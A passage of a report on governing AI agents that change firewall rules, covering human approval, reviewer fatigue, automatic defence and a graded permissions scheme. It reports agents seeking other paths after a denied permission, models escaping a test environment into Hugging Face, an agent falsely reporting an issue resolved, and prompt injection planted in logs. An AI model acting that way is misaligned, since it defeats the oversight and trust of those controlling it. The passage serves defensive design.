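The approval covers only this call. When the code prepares the screen, it computes a fingerprint of the call, a short value that changes if any character of the call changes. The firewall tool runs the call only once, and only if its fingerprint matches the one the employee approved. The fingerprint should also cover the version of the rule list, since a rule's effect depends on its position in the list. If the employee wants to shorten the exception to two hours, the software creates a new request with a new fingerprint.

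If nobody has decided by 15:10, the request expires. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could get a change through by sending the request at three in the morning or by filling the queue until requests timed out.

A refusal also has to stay in force. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for another path after someone denies a permission request. This can help when a programmer wants a job finished, but is dangerous when the employee has refused for a good reason. The software should withdraw the unblocking tool for the rest of the session and link any later request from the same tenant to the refusal.

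Two employees have to approve the same fingerprint before the shared block itself can be deleted, and neither should see the other's decision first. Someone who steals one employee's login then can't make the change. If each employee independently missed 30% of harmful requests, both would miss 9%. The true figure will probably be higher, since both look at the same screen and may overlook the same thing.

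### How often do people catch a bad request?

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, while an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they review plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap is only weak evidence about security.

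Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing the information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links user review to 105 of 290 reports of trouble, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them.

Anthropic also tested approval directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. At one point, the software replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known in the field as approval fatigue. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the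 same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers' own projects weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than an employee responsible for a live firewall. Anthropic was also arguing that its checker should be the default. But the test was large, and the testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end, so their lack of personal stake doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

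A reviewer who clicks through every request adds almost nothing to the checker. The testers caught only six commands that the checker had allowed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone.

That doesn't mean the company should let a model approve firewall changes. In Anthropic's earlier test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A customer's persuasive request for an exception could be mistaken for consent in the same way. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The hosting company could let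 a model add a warning or refuse a request, but not approve one.

People outside the software industry did better than Anthropic's testers, though on a different task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40.3% of those seven. Acceptance was lowest (20.6%) for a public post saying the user was travelling and highest (88.2%) for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of the seven were nearly harmless, so accepting one of those is a much smaller mistake than approving a dangerous command.

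Another group in Yan's study first wrote rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 66.8% of them. The comparison with the other group is imperfect because Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, and "never" rules had already removed some prompts. The result should still concern the hosting company, because "refer to staff" is an "ask" rule, and a policy that uses it for every awkward case leaves the decision to whoever is on duty.

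### How many requests can staff review?

Suppose that the company sends every request to staff. There are 60 a day, 1 in 600 is hostile, and the reviewers miss 30% of the hostile ones. The expected number of bad approvals per day is

60 × 1/600 × 0.30 = 0.03

or about one every 33 days. Over a year, that makes 11 bad changes to a firewall that protects 40,000 sites.

How often the company approves a bad change depends heavily on the share of bad changes its staff miss. It would approve one about every 41 days if they missed 24.2%, as with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, and about every 12 days if they missed 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did. The 30% in the example may well be optimistic, because hostile requests are so rare. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, whereas the company's staff would see one harmful request every ten days, after about 600 honest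 ones.

Reviewers' limited attention is a bigger obstacle than reading time. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 to 39 seconds for their fullest screens, and at that rate 60 requests take less than 40 minutes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second guard nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because each referral uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve by habit.

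Suppose the policy check runs before staff review. It settles 54 of the 60 daily requests and refers the other six to staff. It refuses 80% of the hostile requests, and the remaining 20% are among those six. The last column covers the case in which the lighter load also halves the share of hostile requests that reviewers miss.

| | Staff review everything | Policy check first | Policy check first, fewer misses |
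|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed per day | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Hostile requests reviewed | One in 10 days | One in 50 days | One in 50 days |
| Share of those missed | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Bad approvals | One in 33 days | One in 167 days | One in 333 days |

The check alone makes bad approvals a fifth as common, so most of the gain doesn't depend on better human judgement. It is less certain that reviewers also become more careful. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session but still missed about 83%. Yan's rule-writing group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that reviewed everything, yet approved a larger share of the unwanted actions.

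Reviewing fewer requests also helps honest customers. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with the best screen refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. At that rate, staff would turn away eight or nine honest customers a day if they reviewed all 60 requests, but fewer than one if they reviewed six.

These figures are based on hostile requests arriving at random, but an attacker can choose when to send one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Someone with a hundred cheap hosting accounts could send a hundred routine requests and then the hostile one. The company should limit how many requests each tenant can have waiting and how many each employee reviews in a shift. Requests over these limits should wait or expire.

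The company can also measure its own miss rate instead of using one from a study of programmers. Once a week, the software could add a hostile test request that looks real but can't run, even if someone approves it. If staff approved 10 of 50 such tests in a year, their true miss rate would probably be between 11% and 33%. If they kept wrongly approving one kind of request, the company could stop accepting that kind through the assistant.

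## When may a model change a control without waiting for a person?

A request to the hosting company's staff can wait an hour before it expires. That delay annoys a customer who can't reach his own site, but it may give an intruder who has just entered a network enough time to complete an attack. Many defenders therefore want software to change security controls immediately and have people review the changes afterwards.

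### The case for acting first

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they enter to others on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry.

Criminals also divide the work, with one group breaking in and handing its access to another, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in breaches investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools as it breaks in.

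People are slowest relative to an attack when it is a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) automatically stopped 18.2 million such attacks at the network level, about 8,200 an hour, and 96% of them ended in under ten minutes. If a person spent 35 seconds on each one, about the time reviewers took with the fullest screens in Hossain and colleagues' study, Cloudflare would need 80 people working without a break. Cloudflare (2026) notes in its report on the first half of the year that some record-breaking attacks lasted only 35 seconds.

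Microsoft describes how Defender, its security software, handled an intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more of the attacker's code. After its first alerts, Defender took 102 seconds to decide to cut the computer off from the network and another 26 seconds to do it, and the attack went no further.

However, the 128 seconds start at the first alert, and by Microsoft's timeline the employee may have opened the file as early as 08:30. Microsoft also can't show what would have happened if Defender had waited for an analyst.

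In a second case, an attacker targeted an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. The attacker tried to disable security tools and spread ransomware through Group Policy, which Windows administrators use to send settings to every computer in an organisation. Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender stopped the attacker before they could deploy the ransomware.

Whether to act first depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage that waiting would cause if it is, and M the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is cheaper on average if

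p × D > (1 − p) × M

Microsoft puts the precision of Defender's automatic containment at 99% or higher, so at most one action in a hundred responds to a false alarm. With p = 0.99, acting first does less expected harm unless acting on a false alarm does more than 99 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack. Cutting off one laptop by mistake may waste a few hours of someone's work, while ransomware can stop a whole company, so it is easy to justify acting first on a laptop.

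All these figures come from companies that sell fast responses. But a faster response doesn't help until someone detects the intruder, and Kutscher's report also shows that the median time intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them rose from 11 days to 14. In espionage cases it was 122 days. The need for speed is a reason to automate, but the automation doesn't have to use an LLM. Defender relies on purpose-built models, including decision trees and small language models, rather than a chat assistant.

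### The Australian statement

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a statement on agents and cyber defence on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

The Directorate expects agents to be "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It asks organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to give agents more autonomy and privileges only as confidence in them grows, but it does not specify how much confidence is enough. People should still approve high-impact actions, and the organisation should be able to review an agent's actions, reverse them where necessary and halt the agent. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 recommended using agents only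 for low-risk tasks, whereas the July statement treats those tasks as a starting point.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also allows AI to run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) in parallel at machine speed, while people make the high-impact decisions.

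The same guidance calls for a person to approve "state-changing" actions, which, read literally, would include every block on a firewall. The word "preapproved" suggests that staff could reconcile the two by approving a type of action and its limits in advance, then letting software handle individual cases. The hosting company's policy check works this way for unblocking.

### A defence agent and a support assistant

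Suppose the hosting company's security team adds a second agent that reads the firewall log and blocks attacking addresses across the platform. Customers can't send it messages. The argument from speed is strong for this defence agent, because an attack may spread while a block waits for approval. It is weaker for the support assistant, which mostly removes blocks, because delaying an unblock request doesn't make any attack worse.

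A customer under attack might ask the assistant to block an address, and minutes would matter. But the defence agent can detect the attack from the traffic, without relying on a stranger's claim about which address is responsible.

Convenience can still justify some automatic unblocking. In the formula, p is now the share of honest requests, D the cost of making an honest customer wait, and M the cost of granting a hostile request. Suppose waiting costs an honest customer $20, and one request in 600 is hostile, as in the earlier example. Automatic unblocking pays as long as a wrong unblock costs, on average, less than 599 × $20, or about $12,000. Letting one address back onto one site's public port for a day probably costs less than that. Opening 40,000 sites would cost far more. Attackers may also send more requests once they learn that software grants them, so the company has to keep checking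 the one-in-600 figure.

Customers cannot reach the defence agent, but attackers can still get text to it because it reads the firewall log, as the internal agent in Tenet's demonstration did. CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. The Australian guidance on cyber defence calls for safeguards against prompt injection wherever an organisation feeds logs into an AI system.

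An attacker can also misuse automatic defence without injecting instructions. Enriquez (2026) tested this on Defender in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a SANS Institute research paper. He built a network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder in several of them until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, which made the network's central login system inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

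A precision of 99% offers little protection here, because Defender had correctly recognised an intruder's behaviour and the harm came from the size of its response. Enriquez ran a small laboratory test, and a real attacker would first need access to several accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and exclude particular users or devices where necessary. Excluding the administrators would let them keep logging in but would also leave the most valuable accounts without automatic protection.

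### Limiting the damage of a wrong change

Some automatic changes will be wrong, so the company needs ways to contain them. Ordinary code outside the agent should run these safeguards, because text that has misled an agent can also keep it from correcting itself.

A rule can have an end time, after which the firewall ignores it. Defender's device isolation also expires automatically. Expiry undoes mistakes that nobody notices, such as a block on a visitor who never complains. It doesn't remove an intruder who got in through a temporary opening, and an attacker can wait for a temporary block to end. The defence agent could block an address for one hour at first and double the time whenever the attacks resume.

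Some routers and firewalls undo a change unless someone confirms it. On devices running Juniper's Junos software, the command `commit confirmed 10` applies a change, then restores the previous configuration if the administrator doesn't confirm within ten minutes. This restores access for an administrator who has locked himself out, for example by moving the deny-all rule to the top of the list. It doesn't protect against a rule that allows too much, because he can still log in and confirm it.

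The agent shouldn't confirm its own changes. A separate program outside the network could test a sample of sites and confirm a change only if it can reach port 443 but not port 22. This test would catch the assistant's rule with a source of /0, although port 22 would be open for up to ten minutes. It would miss the /32 version, which opens port 22 only to the customer's address, because the test comes from a different address.

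The company can catch the /32 rule before it takes effect by testing it against a model of the network, a program that works out what traffic a set of rules would allow. It could check whether any address outside the staff range can reach port 22 on any site. Under the original five rules, none can, but with the assistant's rule added, 203.0.113.7 can. Protogeros and colleagues graded their models' repairs with similar simulations. But a simulation only checks what someone thought to test, and it leaves out bugs in the firewall's own software, such as the one behind Cloudflare's outage of December 2025.

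A staged rollout can reveal such bugs while the change affects only a small share of traffic. Suppose the company starts with 400 of its 40,000 sites, and the change breaks one site in 1,000. The chance that at least one of the 400 breaks is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%, so the trial would probably miss the fault. The company would need to try about 3,000 sites for a 95% chance of seeing it. A change that lets in too much traffic may cause no visible errors at any stage. Staging also delays a block against an attack in progress, so it suits planned changes better than emergencies.

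Rate limits contain an agent that makes too many changes. If Defender had been able to disable only two accounts an hour without approval, most of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's test would have kept working while staff investigated. A firewall limit should count the addresses and sites affected as well as the calls, since one call can open every site. An attacker might use up the limit with decoys before the real attack, so requests above the limit should go to a person instead of being dropped.

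Logs help people find out what an agent did. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises logging every action at the system level, in a store the agent can't alter, and checking the results against that log rather than the agent's own summary. In Tenet's demonstration, such a log would have contradicted the agent's report that it had resolved the issue, but it would not have prevented the DNS change. A log also helps only if someone reads it. Zack Korman of the AI security company Embroidery told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' break-ins and still didn't catch them.

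The records should also clearly identify automatic changes. CSO Online describes an incident from spring 2025, recounted by Enriquez, in which Defender responded to a stolen password by disabling the account and restricting logins on several devices. Analysts mistook the restrictions for signs that the attacker was spreading and called in security leadership before they found the cause.

A stop switch should cancel the agent's credential at the firewall. This works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop or a second copy of it is running. The agent must not be able to reach the switch or the accounts and connections that staff need to use it. In Enriquez's test, an administrator with a disabled account could not have logged in to stop anything. The hosting company should therefore keep an emergency account, and an address range for its staff, that no automatic system can block.

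Stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier changes. An attacker would want the defence agent switched off, so only a few employees should be able to stop it, and existing blocks should stay in place when it stops.

### What vendors' assistants may do today

Cloudflare, Cisco and Microsoft draw the line between automatic and approved changes in different places.

Cloudflare's *Agent Lee* documents an assistant in the dashboard where customers manage their sites. The assistant can read an account's settings freely, but it can change DNS records and security rules only after the user approves each change. The user can also restrict it to reading. Cloudflare announced this write access on 15 April 2026 in *Agent Lee adds Write Operations and Generative UI*.

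Ordinary software enforces the approval. The model writes code that calls Cloudflare's management interface, and the code passes through a proxy that holds the credentials and keeps them from the model. As Cloudflare's *Introducing Agent Lee* explains, the proxy inspects each call, lets reads through and blocks writes until the user approves them. The proxy checks only whether a call is a read or a write, not whether it is dangerous, so the user has to judge whether a DNS change is wise.

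Agent Lee is the closest of these products to the hosting company's assistant, because anyone can open a Cloudflare account. It works only within the logged-in user's account and can't query raw logs, which removes one way for planted text to reach it. If the user asks, it can propose reversing a change it made earlier in the conversation, but the user has to approve the reversal.

According to Cisco's *Automate policy rule creation*, the company's firewall assistant creates a rule only after an administrator confirms it. The administrator first describes the rule in ordinary language, answers the assistant's questions, chooses the policy it belongs to and reviews a summary. The assistant can write rules that allow traffic as well as rules that block it. Its copy of the firewall's configuration updates every 24 hours, according to Cisco's FAQ, so its answers may leave out a rule added since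 the last update.

*Optimize firewall policies with Policy Copilot* describes a second Cisco tool, which recommends configurations and looks for conflicts before anyone approves or deploys the configurations. This resembles testing against a model of the network, although Cisco doesn't state on that page how many conflicts the tool finds.

Microsoft lets Defender act without approval and recommends full automation for groups of devices. Even the "semi" setting lets Defender contain an attack without approval, according to Microsoft's set-up instructions. Staff can reverse any of Defender's actions. Microsoft also tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them gradually.

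Whether an action waits for a person varies more with the type of action than with the vendor. Defender's automatic actions take access away from a device or an account, and nobody can request them in a chat. The assistants that accept requests in ordinary language can also grant access, and they wait for a person. Railway's assistant likewise holds destructive operations for the user's review.

### A graded scheme for the hosting company

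The support assistant may carry out an automatic action as soon as the policy check accepts it. For an action that needs approval, it can only send a proposal to the staff. It has no tool for actions marked "never".

| Action | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain in general terms why the firewall blocked the customer's address | Automatic | It changes nothing, and a general answer gives little help to someone testing attacks |
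| Unblock the session's address on the customer's own site, on port 443, for 24 hours | Automatic, once a day | The address regains only the access that the public already has |
| Unblock it again within 24 hours | One employee | The customer may have forgotten his password, or a thief may be guessing it |
| Block an address that the assistant found in a log's free text, on his site only | One employee | A stranger may have planted the address |
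| Open port 22 on his site to his address | One employee | An intruder could reach other tenants on the same server |
| Make an exception to a shared block, for his site only | One employee | The range has sent attacks, and the server holds other tenants' sites |
| Delete a shared block | Two employees | It would expose all 40,000 sites |
| Change DNS records or login and recovery settings | Never | One change can hand over a site's visitors, its email or the whole account |
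| Reorder rules or change logging | Never | No customer needs it, and it can weaken or hide the other protections |
| Change another tenant's settings | Never | The customer has no authority to delegate |
| Change the policy check, the rate limits, the stop switch or its own permissions | Never | It could then remove every other limit in this table |

Cragg would have a person approve every change of access, including the daily unblock. That would be safer if staff examined each request carefully, but it would bring back the review load that the policy check removes. The unblock also meets the Australian conditions better than any other firewall change in the table, because it is narrow, staff approved its limits in advance, and it expires.

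The ban on DNS changes is stricter than Cloudflare's practice. The hosting company's customers seldom need to change their DNS records, and they can do so in the control panel after logging in again with a second factor. A company whose customers edit DNS every day might reasonably require approval for changes instead of banning them.

The defence agent needs the opposite permissions. Without asking, it may block up to a fixed number of addresses across the platform for an hour each, but never the staff's range or the payment services that tenants rely on. Longer or wider blocks need an employee's approval. It has no tool for opening anything, so planted text could at worst make it block the wrong people for a while.

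The company shouldn't make even the daily unblock automatic on the first day. It can run the policy check in audit mode while staff continue to decide every case. At about 50 unblocks a day, it would have 300 cases to compare within a week. If staff agreed with the check on all of them, the true disagreement rate would probably be below 1%. The company would learn much less about attackers. If one request in 600 is hostile, there is only a 39% chance that 300 requests include any hostile ones, so the company would still need its hostile test requests.
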